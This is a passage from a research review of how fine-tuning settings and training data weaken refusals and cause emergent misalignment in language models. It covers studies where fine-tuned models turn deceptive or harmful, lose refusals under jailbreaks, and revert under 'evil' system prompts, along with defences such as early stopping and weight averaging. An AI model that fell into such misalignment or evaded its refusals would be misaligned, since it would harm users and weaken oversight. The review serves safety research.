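| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | 62.5; −10.9 | 56.7; +0.6 | 65.0; −1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Galician | 89.0; −14.3 | 77.5; −0.7 | 90.0; −2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, new facts | 83.3; −9.0 | 69.5; −1.4 | 84.3; −1.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, chemistry | 55.8; −9.6 | 51.7; −0.1 | 56.7; +1.7 |
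| Llama-3-8B, Galician | 97.0; −8.5 | 94.0; −1.8 | 98.5; −0.5 |

FINCH matched standard training on the new tasks and prevented 93 percent of the total drop in general benchmark scores. The low learning rate prevented 92 percent, so FINCH's main advantage over it was in learning the new tasks. FINCH's lead there ranged from 4.5 points on Galician with Llama to 17.5 points on new facts with Qwen.

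The comparison is somewhat biased against low rates. Prashant and colleagues chose the highest rate that kept average forgetting under 2 points and trained for at most five epochs. A model trained for longer might have learned more of the new facts, though it might also have forgotten more. The lowest rate they tried was 5 × 10⁻⁶, the harmful "high" rate in the MedCalc experiment, so the two papers disagree less than their advice suggests. Lin and colleagues found that their models already gave most of the MedCalc tokens a high probability, so small updates were enough to learn the task. Facts about invented authors are all new to a model, and learning them takes larger updates.

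The theory explains FINCH's success less well than the table suggests. Prashant and colleagues used AdamW, whose step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so the factor √L doesn't follow from their argument. Their bound on total forgetting also grows with the number of steps, much like the error they criticize in the earlier theory. FINCH may work simply because it acts as a long warmup, which fits the finding that most of the drift happens early. Comparing FINCH with a fixed schedule that raises the learning rate along the same curve would show whether adjusting the rate to the loss adds anything.

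Still, FINCH reached nearly the same task scores as standard training with much less forgetting, which is hard to explain if only the amount of learning matters. FINCH also reduced the loss of truthfulness, the measure closest to safety in these experiments. On a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3-4B lost 13.9 points after standard training on the new facts and 2.6 after FINCH.

### Does emergent misalignment follow different rules?

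The experiments on emergent misalignment seem to contradict these results. In *Evil Spectra*, the learning rate appeared to affect alignment only through the final training loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They tried cosine schedules with and without restarts, different warmup lengths, and cyclic schedules that repeatedly raise and lower the rate.

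They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. On 24 questions, the largest gap in alignment score was 16 to 17 points out of 100. With more questions, it shrank to about 2 points on 320 harmful requests and about 4 on 200 ordinary questions. Searching for the largest gap tends to pick out noise, so even these figures probably overstate the real difference.

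This is good evidence that the shape of the schedule mattered little in that setup. It is weaker evidence about the overall level of the learning rate, which Rofin and colleagues varied. The search would also miss a much better aligned run if its loss were even slightly higher.

In a test on GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 0.03 times its usual value and avoided 76.5 percent of the misalignment while keeping 97.7 percent of the task performance. They had no checkpoints from the normal run, so they couldn't check whether stopping that run earlier would have worked as well.

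The studies may conflict because they used different training methods. Both studies that found little effect at matched loss used LoRA, while the forgetting experiments mostly trained all the weights. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code with both methods. Over four runs of each, 3.4 percent of answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning. Misalignment can differ between the methods even when training loss is similar. Full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ reached about the same training loss as LoRA, but only 6 of 800 answers were misaligned, compared with 2 of 800 after training on secure code.

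The experiment can't show whether the learning rate matters in full fine-tuning, because misalignment stayed near zero at every rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. With LoRA, both the rank and the learning rate affected misalignment, but they also changed how well the model learned the task.

Model size may also explain why the results differ. Most of the clearest evidence on forgetting at matched loss comes from models with 1 billion weights, while Zhang and colleagues used one with 32 billion. Drake and Eberstadt found that low-rank LoRA caused a marked rise in misalignment at 32 billion weights but not at 7 or 14 billion. No comparable results across model sizes show whether the learning rate affects forgetting less in larger models.

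The findings most plausibly differ because the researchers measured different things. Training on bad advice directly teaches a model to give bad advice, and emergent misalignment is a broader form of the same behavior, so it should grow as the training loss falls. Forgetting science facts is a side effect that the loss on conversation data doesn't measure, so the learning rate can affect it more at the same training loss. If this is right, both sets of findings can be true. Refusals could follow either pattern, depending on whether the fine-tuning data teach the model to comply with harmful requests or merely disturb the weights that support refusing.

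### An experiment that would decide

Researchers would have to measure forgetting, refusals and emergent misalignment in the same runs to separate the three explanations. Bad medical advice would be better training data than insecure code, because it also causes misalignment under full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt report misalignment rates of about 24 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 19 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model.

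The researchers would train chat models of both sizes with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, at constant learning rates spanning at least a factor of ten. They would save checkpoints often, briefly lower the rate before measuring each one, and compare checkpoints with equal loss on a fixed sample of the training data. They would also record the KL divergence from the starting model on ordinary prompts and on harmful requests.

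An experiment would need several runs per setting, because in one of five runs by Drake and Eberstadt, LoRA caused no more misalignment in the chat model than secure code did. It would also need many answers per checkpoint. At a misalignment rate near 20 percent, 800 answers per checkpoint would give a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference between two checkpoints, even if all the answers were independent.

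If, at the same training loss, the learning rate affected general knowledge but not misalignment under either training method, the difference in outcomes measured would explain the conflicting results. If it affected misalignment only under full fine-tuning, that would suggest the conflict came from the training method. If the effect on misalignment weakened in the larger model, that would suggest the conflict came from model size. If runs with the same KL divergence forgot the same amount regardless of learning rate, the learning rate would affect forgetting only through how much it changed the model's outputs.

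## Does harmless fine-tuning data weaken refusals at careful settings?

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested whether harmless data can weaken refusals. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, after removing 1,902 safety-related examples. The harmful-response rate rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent, even though they followed the model's official fine-tuning recipe. Researchers still disagree about how much of this damage comes from the settings and how much would happen at any useful setting.

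### The first grid of settings

Qi and colleagues repeated the run with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. The last two columns give the harmful-response rate at each learning rate.

| Batch size | Steps in one epoch (approximate) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,130 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 1,570 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 780 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 (official recipe) | 390 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

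Every run used each example once, so a smaller batch also meant more steps. The run with batches of 16 and the higher rate took eight times as many steps as the official recipe, at two and a half times the learning rate, so its training budget was 20 times as large. The grid can't show whether small batches do harm through noisier gradients or only through extra steps. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) had the same problem in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, where they fine-tuned on 100 math problems chosen for their similarity to harmful data. Batches of 10 or 20 weakened refusals much more than batches of 50, but they also meant ten or five steps per epoch instead of two.

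The learning rate seems to matter more than the number of steps. Training with batches of 16 at the lower rate used about three times the training budget of batches of 128 at the higher rate, yet it did less harm (23.6 against 34.2 percent). This may be because noisy gradients partly cancel under Adam, so the extra steps moved the weights less than the budget suggests. Guan and colleagues, who trained on outliers from harmless datasets, saw harm climb to a plateau at rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵ and suggested a lower rate as a simple remedy.

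Training for more epochs did not steadily increase harmful responses. At the official settings, Llama's harmful-response rate was 16.1 percent after one epoch, 16.7 percent after three and 13.0 percent after five. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 5.5 percent before fine-tuning, then 31.8, 27.3 and 23.0 percent after the same numbers of epochs. Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting made the models worse at answering harmful requests.

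The GPT-3.5 figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and on Dolly and found that its harmfulness score fell below the original model's. They suspect OpenAI had added safeguards to its fine-tuning service.

### The case that poor settings cause the damage

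In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor optimization causes much of the damage. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which acts like a larger batch by combining the gradients of several batches before each step. They tested refusals on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. GPT-4o also rated the answers from 1 (safe) to 5. To measure usefulness, they had GPT-4o score answers out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of general questions.

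| Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on | Harmful responses | Mean harm rating | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, default settings | 15.96% | 1.594 | 4.46 |
| Dolly, tuned settings | 4.62% | 1.338 | 4.89 |
| Dolly, weight averaging | 2.70% | 1.024 | 4.33 |
| Alpaca, default settings | 18.46% | 1.634 | 4.98 |
| Alpaca, tuned settings | 8.08% | 1.340 | 4.67 |
| Alpaca, weight averaging | 3.08% | 1.052 | 5.38 |

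To check that the low-rate models had not just learned less, Kim and colleagues trained them for more epochs and compared them with the others at similar MT-Bench scores. The low-rate models still refused more harmful requests. This comparison is useful but imprecise, because MT-Bench tests general ability, not how much a model has learned from Dolly. The paper also gives scores of both 3.88 and 4.46 for what appears to be the same Dolly model, so small differences in score mean little.

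Tuning the settings appears to help less when GPT-4o scores the responses. On Dolly, tuned settings cut harmful responses by 71 percent according to the phrase search, but they brought the mean GPT-4o rating only 43 percent of the way back to 1.

The baseline is a bigger problem. Kim and colleagues present their result as a reduction from the 16.1 percent reported in earlier work, but that figure came from a different set of requests and a GPT-4 judge. When Qi and colleagues tested the same Alpaca model on AdvBench with a phrase search, the rate was only 5.2 percent, lower than the 8.08 percent that Kim and colleagues reached on Alpaca after tuning the training settings. Kim and colleagues' default runs apparently used 16 examples per step, compared with 128 in the official recipe. If the two teams' phrase lists and system prompts were similar, tuning the settings mostly removed damage that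 the small batches had added, and the official recipe would have done at least as well.

Tuned settings also left more damage in other models. After training on Dolly, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 63.5 percent of the AdvBench requests at default settings and 13.3 percent at tuned ones. For Phi-3, the rates were 49.0 and 18.3 percent. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, the tuned versions of the three models still failed 49 to 67 percent of the time. The paper doesn't give the rates before fine-tuning, so some of these failures may predate it.

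### Safety basins and weight averaging

Kim and colleagues explain their results using the safety basin, which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024. The basin is a region of weight space around the aligned model in which the model keeps refusing. Small steps keep the model inside the basin, while large ones can move it out. In their review of this work, Wang and colleagues add that fine-tuning moves a model away from the basin when the best weights for the new task differ from the best weights for safety.

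To test the idea, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights. Once the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.004 per weight, the model had lost its refusals, while its usefulness declined slowly. Refusals are therefore more fragile than general ability. But noise of that size moves a model with 7 billion weights a distance of about 335, and the fine-tuned models in the paper's plot of harm against distance lie within about 6 of the start. If both figures refer to the same model and use Euclidean distance, random noise had to move the weights more than 50 times as far as fine-tuning did to cause comparable damage. The basin would then be very narrow in the directions of fine-tuning and wide in most others. This agrees with the Korean experiment in *Lost in Refusal*, where random updates as large as the actual fine-tuning update did almost no harm.

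Their own remedy is to average the weights during training:

average_t = μ × average_(t−1) + (1 − μ) × θ_t

Here θ_t are the weights after step t, and the average begins at the starting model. The results in the table appear to use μ = 0.25, though the paper gives 0.1 elsewhere. With μ = 0.01, harmful responses on Dolly rose to 10.2 percent. With μ = 0.4 they fell to zero, but the MT-Bench score dropped to 3.29.

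The formula as printed can't explain this success. The starting model's share of the average after t steps is μ^t, which is less than one in a million after ten steps at μ = 0.25. The average would then be almost the same as the latest weights. The results make more sense if the program mixed the *original* weights back in after each step and continued from the mixture. In that case, if every step moved the weights by the same amount u, their distance from the start would settle at

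(1 − μ)/μ × u

or three steps' worth at μ = 0.25, however long the run. This would also explain why harmful responses rose to 12.1 percent when Kim and colleagues averaged only every fifth step, since the weights could then drift five times as far.

If this reading is right, weight averaging strongly and explicitly pulls the model towards its starting weights, and its success supports the view that staying close to them preserves refusals. However, a more conventional method, adding a squared penalty on weight changes to the loss, worked badly. When Kim and colleagues tried it, 14.4 percent of responses were still harmful after fine-tuning on Dolly and 18.5 percent after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and MT-Bench scores fell. They report only one version of the penalty, so a stronger one might have worked better.

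### Some harmless data do almost no damage

The same paper provides the strongest evidence against blaming the settings. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned on ORCA, a set of instructions with detailed explanations from GPT-4. Harmful responses were 0.0 percent after training on 15,000 examples and 0.19 percent after 50,000, with MT-Bench scores similar to those for Alpaca. A long run on ORCA therefore preserved refusals, even though an equally long run on another harmless dataset weakened them.

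The phrase search may exaggerate this contrast. Its list of refusal phrases includes single words such as "illegal" and "unethical", and a long explanation is more likely to contain one of them even when it complies with the request. Kim and colleagues also don't mention removing safety-related examples from ORCA, as Qi and colleagues did with Alpaca.

Even so, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between datasets in a much larger comparison with better scoring, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained seven chat models of 8 to 32 billion weights on five harmless datasets, with three random seeds each. Every run used LoRA at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for 200 steps with batches of 8, and two judge models scored the answers. The table shows how many runs raised compliance with harmful requests by at least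 10 percentage points.

| Data | Runs with weakened refusals | Median rise in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | 15 of 21 | 15 points |

Training on school math or medical exam questions changed compliance by only a few points, except that math raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. With identical settings, the data largely determined whether refusals weakened, though data that was harmless for one model could weaken refusals in another.

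The answers in fine-tuning data seem to affect safety more than the questions do. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was far less harmful than one trained on the original answers with the same settings. With the Dolly questions, it was even slightly safer after one epoch than before fine-tuning. A model's own answers are close to what it would have said anyway, so this result is consistent both with the view that safety depends on the data and with the view that it depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model's outputs.

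Choosing better examples from a dataset does not always keep fine-tuning from weakening refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected harmless examples whose gradients conflicted less with safety. In one setup this cut the attack success rate from 83.0 to 54.2 percent, still far too high for a model meant to refuse. They conclude that ordinary drift from harmless fine-tuning is enough to disrupt refusals.

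### Careful settings in other languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested whether gentler training would help outside English. They had Gemini write 1,000 harmless prompts and answers modeled on Dolly, translated them into eight languages, and fine-tuned small models on each version with LoRA at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The LoRA scaling factor α / r was 8 in their main runs. They repeated the runs for three models and three languages with a factor of 2, which they call conservative.

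Each cell below gives the percentage of 440 harmful requests that the model answered before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning with the factor of 2, and after fine-tuning with the factor of 8. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over three seeds.

| Model and training language | Requests in English | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, English | 30.2; 44.1; 65.5 | same |
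| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | 30.2; 36.8; 72.0 | 17.7; 42.5; 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Hindi | 30.2; 44.8; 76.8 | 16.6; 43.3; 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, English | 34.5; 35.0; 38.4 | same |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese | 34.5; 42.1; 49.5 | 13.2; 25.9; 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 34.5; 43.0; 50.5 | 23.0; 25.3; 13.7 |

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that all the models drifted significantly even with the conservative setting. This conclusion is too strong for Llama trained in English, which moved by half a point. The third model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, but it also complied with fewer harmless ones, so it had probably just become worse overall.

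The gentler setting helped on English requests, preventing 61 to 84 percent of the rise in Gemma. It was much less reliable on requests in the training language, like the lower learning rate in the Korean experiment, and made no difference for Gemma in Hindi or Llama in Portuguese. But Hawkins and colleagues changed only the LoRA scaling and kept the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵, so they haven't shown that a much lower learning rate would fail too.

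### When training on refusals makes a model less safe

Safety training concentrates on English. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to extend it to other languages through distillation, which trains one model on another's output. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three smaller models on its replies, most of which were refusals. They then tested the smaller models on 3,150 other harmful prompts.

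After fine-tuning on harmless data, all three models gave a larger share of unsafe answers. The share rose from 5.0 to 21.6 percent in Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7 to 8.3 percent in Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5 to 13.9 percent in Llama-3-8B, though the Llama increase was within the variation between repeated runs. None of the learning rates tested, from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, produced a net improvement in safety.

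This is weaker evidence against careful settings than it may seem. Zhang and colleagues wanted the training to make the models *safer*, so a learning rate that left refusals unchanged would also have counted as a failure. They don't give results for individual rates. Their data were also unusual, since every prompt was harmful or sensitive and some of the teacher's replies discussed the subject at length.

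Filtering the training data worked better than changing the learning rate. A judge model classified 57 percent of the teacher's replies as simple refusals. Training only on those brought unsafe answers down to 5.9 percent in Llama and 4.0 percent in Qwen, both lower than before fine-tuning. In Gemma they still rose, but to 12.0 percent instead of 21.6. Some of this improvement may have come from training for fewer steps, since the dataset was smaller and the number of epochs stayed the same. The filter also removed replies that were not refusals at all, including any in which o1-mini had complied.

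### Differences between identical runs

Many of these comparisons rest on one run per setting, which is risky because results can vary with the random seed. Fraser and colleagues repeated each run with five random seeds and kept everything else the same. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73 to 82 percent. Cao and colleagues found a median gap of 5 points between the highest and lowest of three seeds, and the largest gap was 26 points.

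A gap of 5 points is as large as some differences in the 2023 grid, such as the one between batch sizes of 16 and 32 at the lower learning rate. It is too small to explain the difference between 16.1 and 46.4 percent, and chance is also unlikely to explain why Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of Cao and colleagues' runs. The main effects of settings and data are therefore probably real, but single runs can't reliably rank similar settings.

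### What careful settings leave behind

A learning rate that does limited damage to one model can be very harmful to another. Cao and colleagues also trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B at 2 × 10⁻⁵, the rate in the official Llama-2 recipe. After 200 steps on general instructions or code, the model complied with 54 to 84 percent of harmful requests, up from 0.7 percent. In the study by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2 reached only 16.1 percent after about 390 steps at the same rate. That study counted only the most harmful answers, and the two scored answers differently, so the true gap is probably smaller. A gap would still fit the finding by Springer and colleagues that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to fine-tuning.

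Shortening the run also prevents only part of the damage. In the LoRA runs that weakened refusals, compliance rose by a median of 22 points over 200 steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps, so stopping there would have avoided only about 60 percent of the increase.

Stopping early can select a model that is both more harmful and less accurate than one trained for longer. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should choose settings by accuracy on the new task, as practitioners do. They trained four models for five epochs on math, science and reading tasks. Harm usually peaked in the first or second epoch and then fell, while accuracy was generally highest at the end. The most accurate checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to between 3.6 and 7.8 percent of requests,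 depending on the task, compared with 5.1 percent before fine-tuning. For some other models, the harm scores for multiple-choice tasks are unreliable because the answers were incoherent. Fraser and colleagues, who trained on general instructions, saw harm stay level or keep rising over five epochs, so the later drop in harm may depend on the training data.

The early damage may come from a change in a small part of what the model computes. Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each aligned model. They then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before, even in models that complied with most harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the separation shrank to a median of 38 percent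 of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87 percent in the others. The probe was less accurate on requests from other sources, and the experiment doesn't prove that this change causes the compliance. But it suggests that the models still represent harmful requests as harmful and have partly lost the step that turns that representation into a refusal.

Careful settings avoid the extra damage to refusals that high learning rates, strong LoRA scaling and unnecessary steps cause. That extra damage was about 40 to 85 percent of the total in the English tests where fine-tuning clearly weakened refusals. Careful settings don't reliably prevent the damage that general instruction data do in the first few dozen steps, and they help less in other languages. A developer who needs to prevent the remaining damage should change the training answers as well as the learning rate,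 and test refusals in every language the model will serve.

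## Does broad misalignment come only from training too long?

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and some of its answers to unrelated questions became harmful or deceptive. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein argue that developers can usually avoid this by stopping training earlier, because models learn the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. Their results on insecure code mostly fit this claim, but those on medical advice don't.

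### Clean checkpoints on insecure code

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. They trained each open model once on insecure code and once on secure code, for about 40 steps. They repeated both runs with a second random seed, but one model's alignment scores for that seed are missing.

Each model completed 240 sentences three times, and a judge model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10, with 10 fully aligned. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun. A run counted as misaligned if the insecure-code model scored significantly lower than the secure-code model (p < 0.05).

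Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned on both seeds, and three more were misaligned on one. The gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models tended to grow with model size (r = 0.67), though *Evil Spectra* found no such trend above 1 billion weights.

For each affected run, the table gives the latest checkpoint without a significant gap and how much of the model's final skill at writing insecure code it had gained by then.

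| Affected run | Final gap (points) | Last clean step | Task skill at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |

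In five of the seven runs, the clean checkpoint kept at least 90 percent of the task skill. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly the whole task by step 8, so the rest of the run mainly added misalignment.

The lower learning rate may have closed less of GPT-4o's gap than the reported 76.5 percent. That figure is based on a drop from 2.38 to 0.56 points, but other scores in the paper imply an original gap of only 1.34 points on what appears to be the same test. If the gap started at 1.34 points, the lower rate would have removed 58 percent of it.

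### When misalignment arrives with the task

Schreiber and Goldstein describe two patterns of learning, which they regard as ends of a spectrum. In "solve-then-generalize" learning, the model first masters the narrow task, and further updates then change related behavior too. In "generalize-first" learning, the model acquires something broad, such as a tendency to deceive, and learns the narrow task along with it. Early stopping works well only for the first pattern.

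The insecure-code models showed both patterns on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Thirteen runs became significantly less truthful. In 11 of them, a clean checkpoint kept at least 93 percent of the task skill. In the other two, truthfulness fell as the model learned the task, or before. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was already losing truthfulness at step 3, when it had learned 5.9 percent of the task, and Llama-3.1-70B at step 12, when it had made no measurable progress on it.

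Step 36 of that DeepSeek run is listed as clean in the table above, but by then the model had been significantly less truthful for most of the run, so a checkpoint can pass one safety test and fail another.

The general claim fits training on reckless medical advice less well. All 12 open models became misaligned after this training, including the one with 4 billion weights. In 11 of them, the last clean checkpoint came within the first four steps, when the training loss had completed an average of 38.6 percent of its eventual fall, and at most 72.4 percent. The twelfth model had no clean checkpoint. Untruthfulness affected only seven models and usually came later. Four of the seven had a clean checkpoint with at least 90 percent of the fall in loss.

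These percentages can't be compared directly with those for code, where the paper measured skill at the task itself. A model might give convincingly bad medical advice well before its loss stops falling. The sentence test also covers human safety and harm, which overlap with the medical training data, so some of the early misalignment may be close to what the models were learning to do. Even so, training for too long can't explain misalignment that appears within the first few steps of a 40-step run.

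### Is a clean checkpoint unharmed?

A checkpoint counted as clean if its gap was not statistically significant, but a large gap can fail to reach significance when the measurement is noisy. At the end of training, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a gap of 1.34 points on its first seed and counted as unaffected (p = 0.205), while Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a gap of 1.02. The p-value for the DeepSeek run implies a 95 percent interval from about −0.7 to 3.4 points, which includes both zero and 3.06, the gap in one of the worst-affected runs.

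The search method makes this worse. It started at the end of training and accepted the first checkpoint that passed, so each late checkpoint had a chance to pass by luck.

A significance test also cannot distinguish a late onset from slow, steady growth. For most of the instruction-tuned models, the reported p-values imply that a gap had to reach roughly 0.35 to 0.55 points to be significant. If Qwen3-235B's gap had grown in a straight line from the first step to its final 1.02 or 1.21 points, it would have crossed that level between steps 12 and 23. The last checkpoints without a significant gap were at steps 24 and 12, which is about what steady growth would produce.

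DeepSeek-V3.1 is better evidence for a late onset, because in one run its gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. But Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment rose more gradually in most of the models and datasets they tried, increasing roughly logarithmically as training loss fell.

Stopping early can still be worthwhile if misalignment grows steadily, because task skill often levels off first. The chosen checkpoint may be somewhat misaligned, so a developer could decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable and accept a checkpoint only if the gap's whole confidence interval lies below that limit.

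Schreiber and Goldstein also checked whether hostile instructions could bring the misalignment back. They gave two models system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), including one that told the model to be evil, and counted completions that scored 3 or less as misaligned. With the "evil" prompt, 36 percent of DeepSeek-V3.1's completions were misaligned after secure-code training, 45 percent at the early-stopped checkpoint and 74 percent after full insecure-code training. Early stopping apparently prevented most of the increase from insecure-code training.

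Qwen3-235B did much worse. With three hostile prompts, the early-stopped model gave 43 to 48 percent misaligned completions, compared with 52 to 53 percent for the fully trained model and 21 to 27 percent for the secure-code model. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that early stopping prevented misalignment from forming in DeepSeek but only suppressed its expression in Qwen.

### Strong effects in small models and short runs

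Other researchers have produced strong misalignment in much smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Ed Turner and Anna Soligo (2025) set out to make small, clearly misaligned models that others could study. They fine-tuned nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Every model became misaligned on every dataset.

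After one epoch of training all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, up to 36 percent of its answers were misaligned. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model needed three epochs to reach 10 percent, so the length of training mattered more for some models than for others.

They also got misalignment rates of 9.5 to 21.5 percent from a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, attached to a single layer of the Qwen model. This experiment can't isolate the effect of the learning rate, because they raised it and the LoRA scaling factor at the same time.

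Differences in training data explain much of the apparent conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein. In earlier work, the coding version of Qwen-32B gave misaligned answers only 6 percent of the time after training on insecure code, and the ordinary chat version showed no clear effect. When Turner and Soligo trained Qwen-32B on the three advice datasets, 18 to 39 percent of its answers were misaligned. The finding that only two of 12 models are consistently vulnerable therefore applies to insecure code, since Schreiber and Goldstein's own training runs on medical data affected all 12.

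In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why misalignment spreads more easily from advice datasets than from code. They measured the distance between 822 test prompts and the training prompts in the model's internal activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the models gave the most harmful answers to the closest prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the advice datasets, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, which may account for part of the correlation.

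Li and colleagues then rewrote datasets in another format while keeping their content, for example by turning medical advice into code that returned the same advice. Data formatted as advice caused more misalignment than data formatted as code, and changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. The usual test questions resemble requests for advice, so a model trained on bad advice doesn't have to generalize as far to give misaligned answers to them.

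How far misalignment spreads seems to depend more on the type of task than on the subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). A model trained on bad answers in one subject was often nearly as misaligned in the others, but misalignment spread less evenly between tasks. Because the spread depends on the data, a stopping point that worked for insecure code may be too late for bad advice.

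### Looking for an early warning

Early stopping would be easier if a milder failure reliably appeared before the dangerous ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) propose hallucination (making up facts) as that warning sign. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on flawed medical or math answers and tested it every two steps.

Misalignment also came early on medical data, where hallucination began to rise at step 2 and malicious behavior at steps 14 to 16, within the first 4 percent of training. By step 20, the malice score had reached 31 out of 100 with mildly bad data and 47 with strongly bad data.

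The warning may also be shorter than Park and colleagues suggest. They report that hallucination came first by 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, but the onsets they give are only 12 to 14 steps apart. On math data, hallucination rose while malice stayed near zero, so stopping at the first sign of hallucination would have ended training for no benefit. They didn't test early stopping.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs, the order was roughly reversed, with broad misalignment usually coming first and the loss of truthfulness later, if at all. The results may disagree because repeating a common misconception is different from inventing a fact. That difference also makes "truthfulness" too vague to serve as a warning signal. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work by Arnold and Lörch in which alignment degraded last, after changes in style and persona.

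A signal inside the model could save the trouble of testing its behavior. Turner and Soligo's team reported an abrupt transition during training, and Rao and colleagues looked for the same thing in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. At each step, they compared the LoRA weights with their values five steps earlier and five steps later. If a and b are the differences from the current weights, the measure is

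cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

This measure equals −1 when the weights move in a straight line and +1 when they turn back completely. It spiked near step 200 when Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, but not when they then switched the model to safe advice and back to risky advice. They concluded that such signals don't consistently track misaligned behavior, so a developer would still need to test the model's answers.

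### Penalties and safety data as alternatives

Early stopping requires no change to the training data or the loss, but developers must save checkpoints and test each one for safety. Schreiber and Goldstein's version also needs a second run on matched safe data, which a developer with an ordinary dataset won't usually have. And when a model becomes misaligned as it learns the task, stopping early gives up much of the task performance that the training was meant to produce.

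In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested methods that let the run finish. One adds a penalty of 0.1 times the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the fine-tuning data. Another mixes in randomly chosen harmless instructions and answers equal to 5 percent of the dataset.

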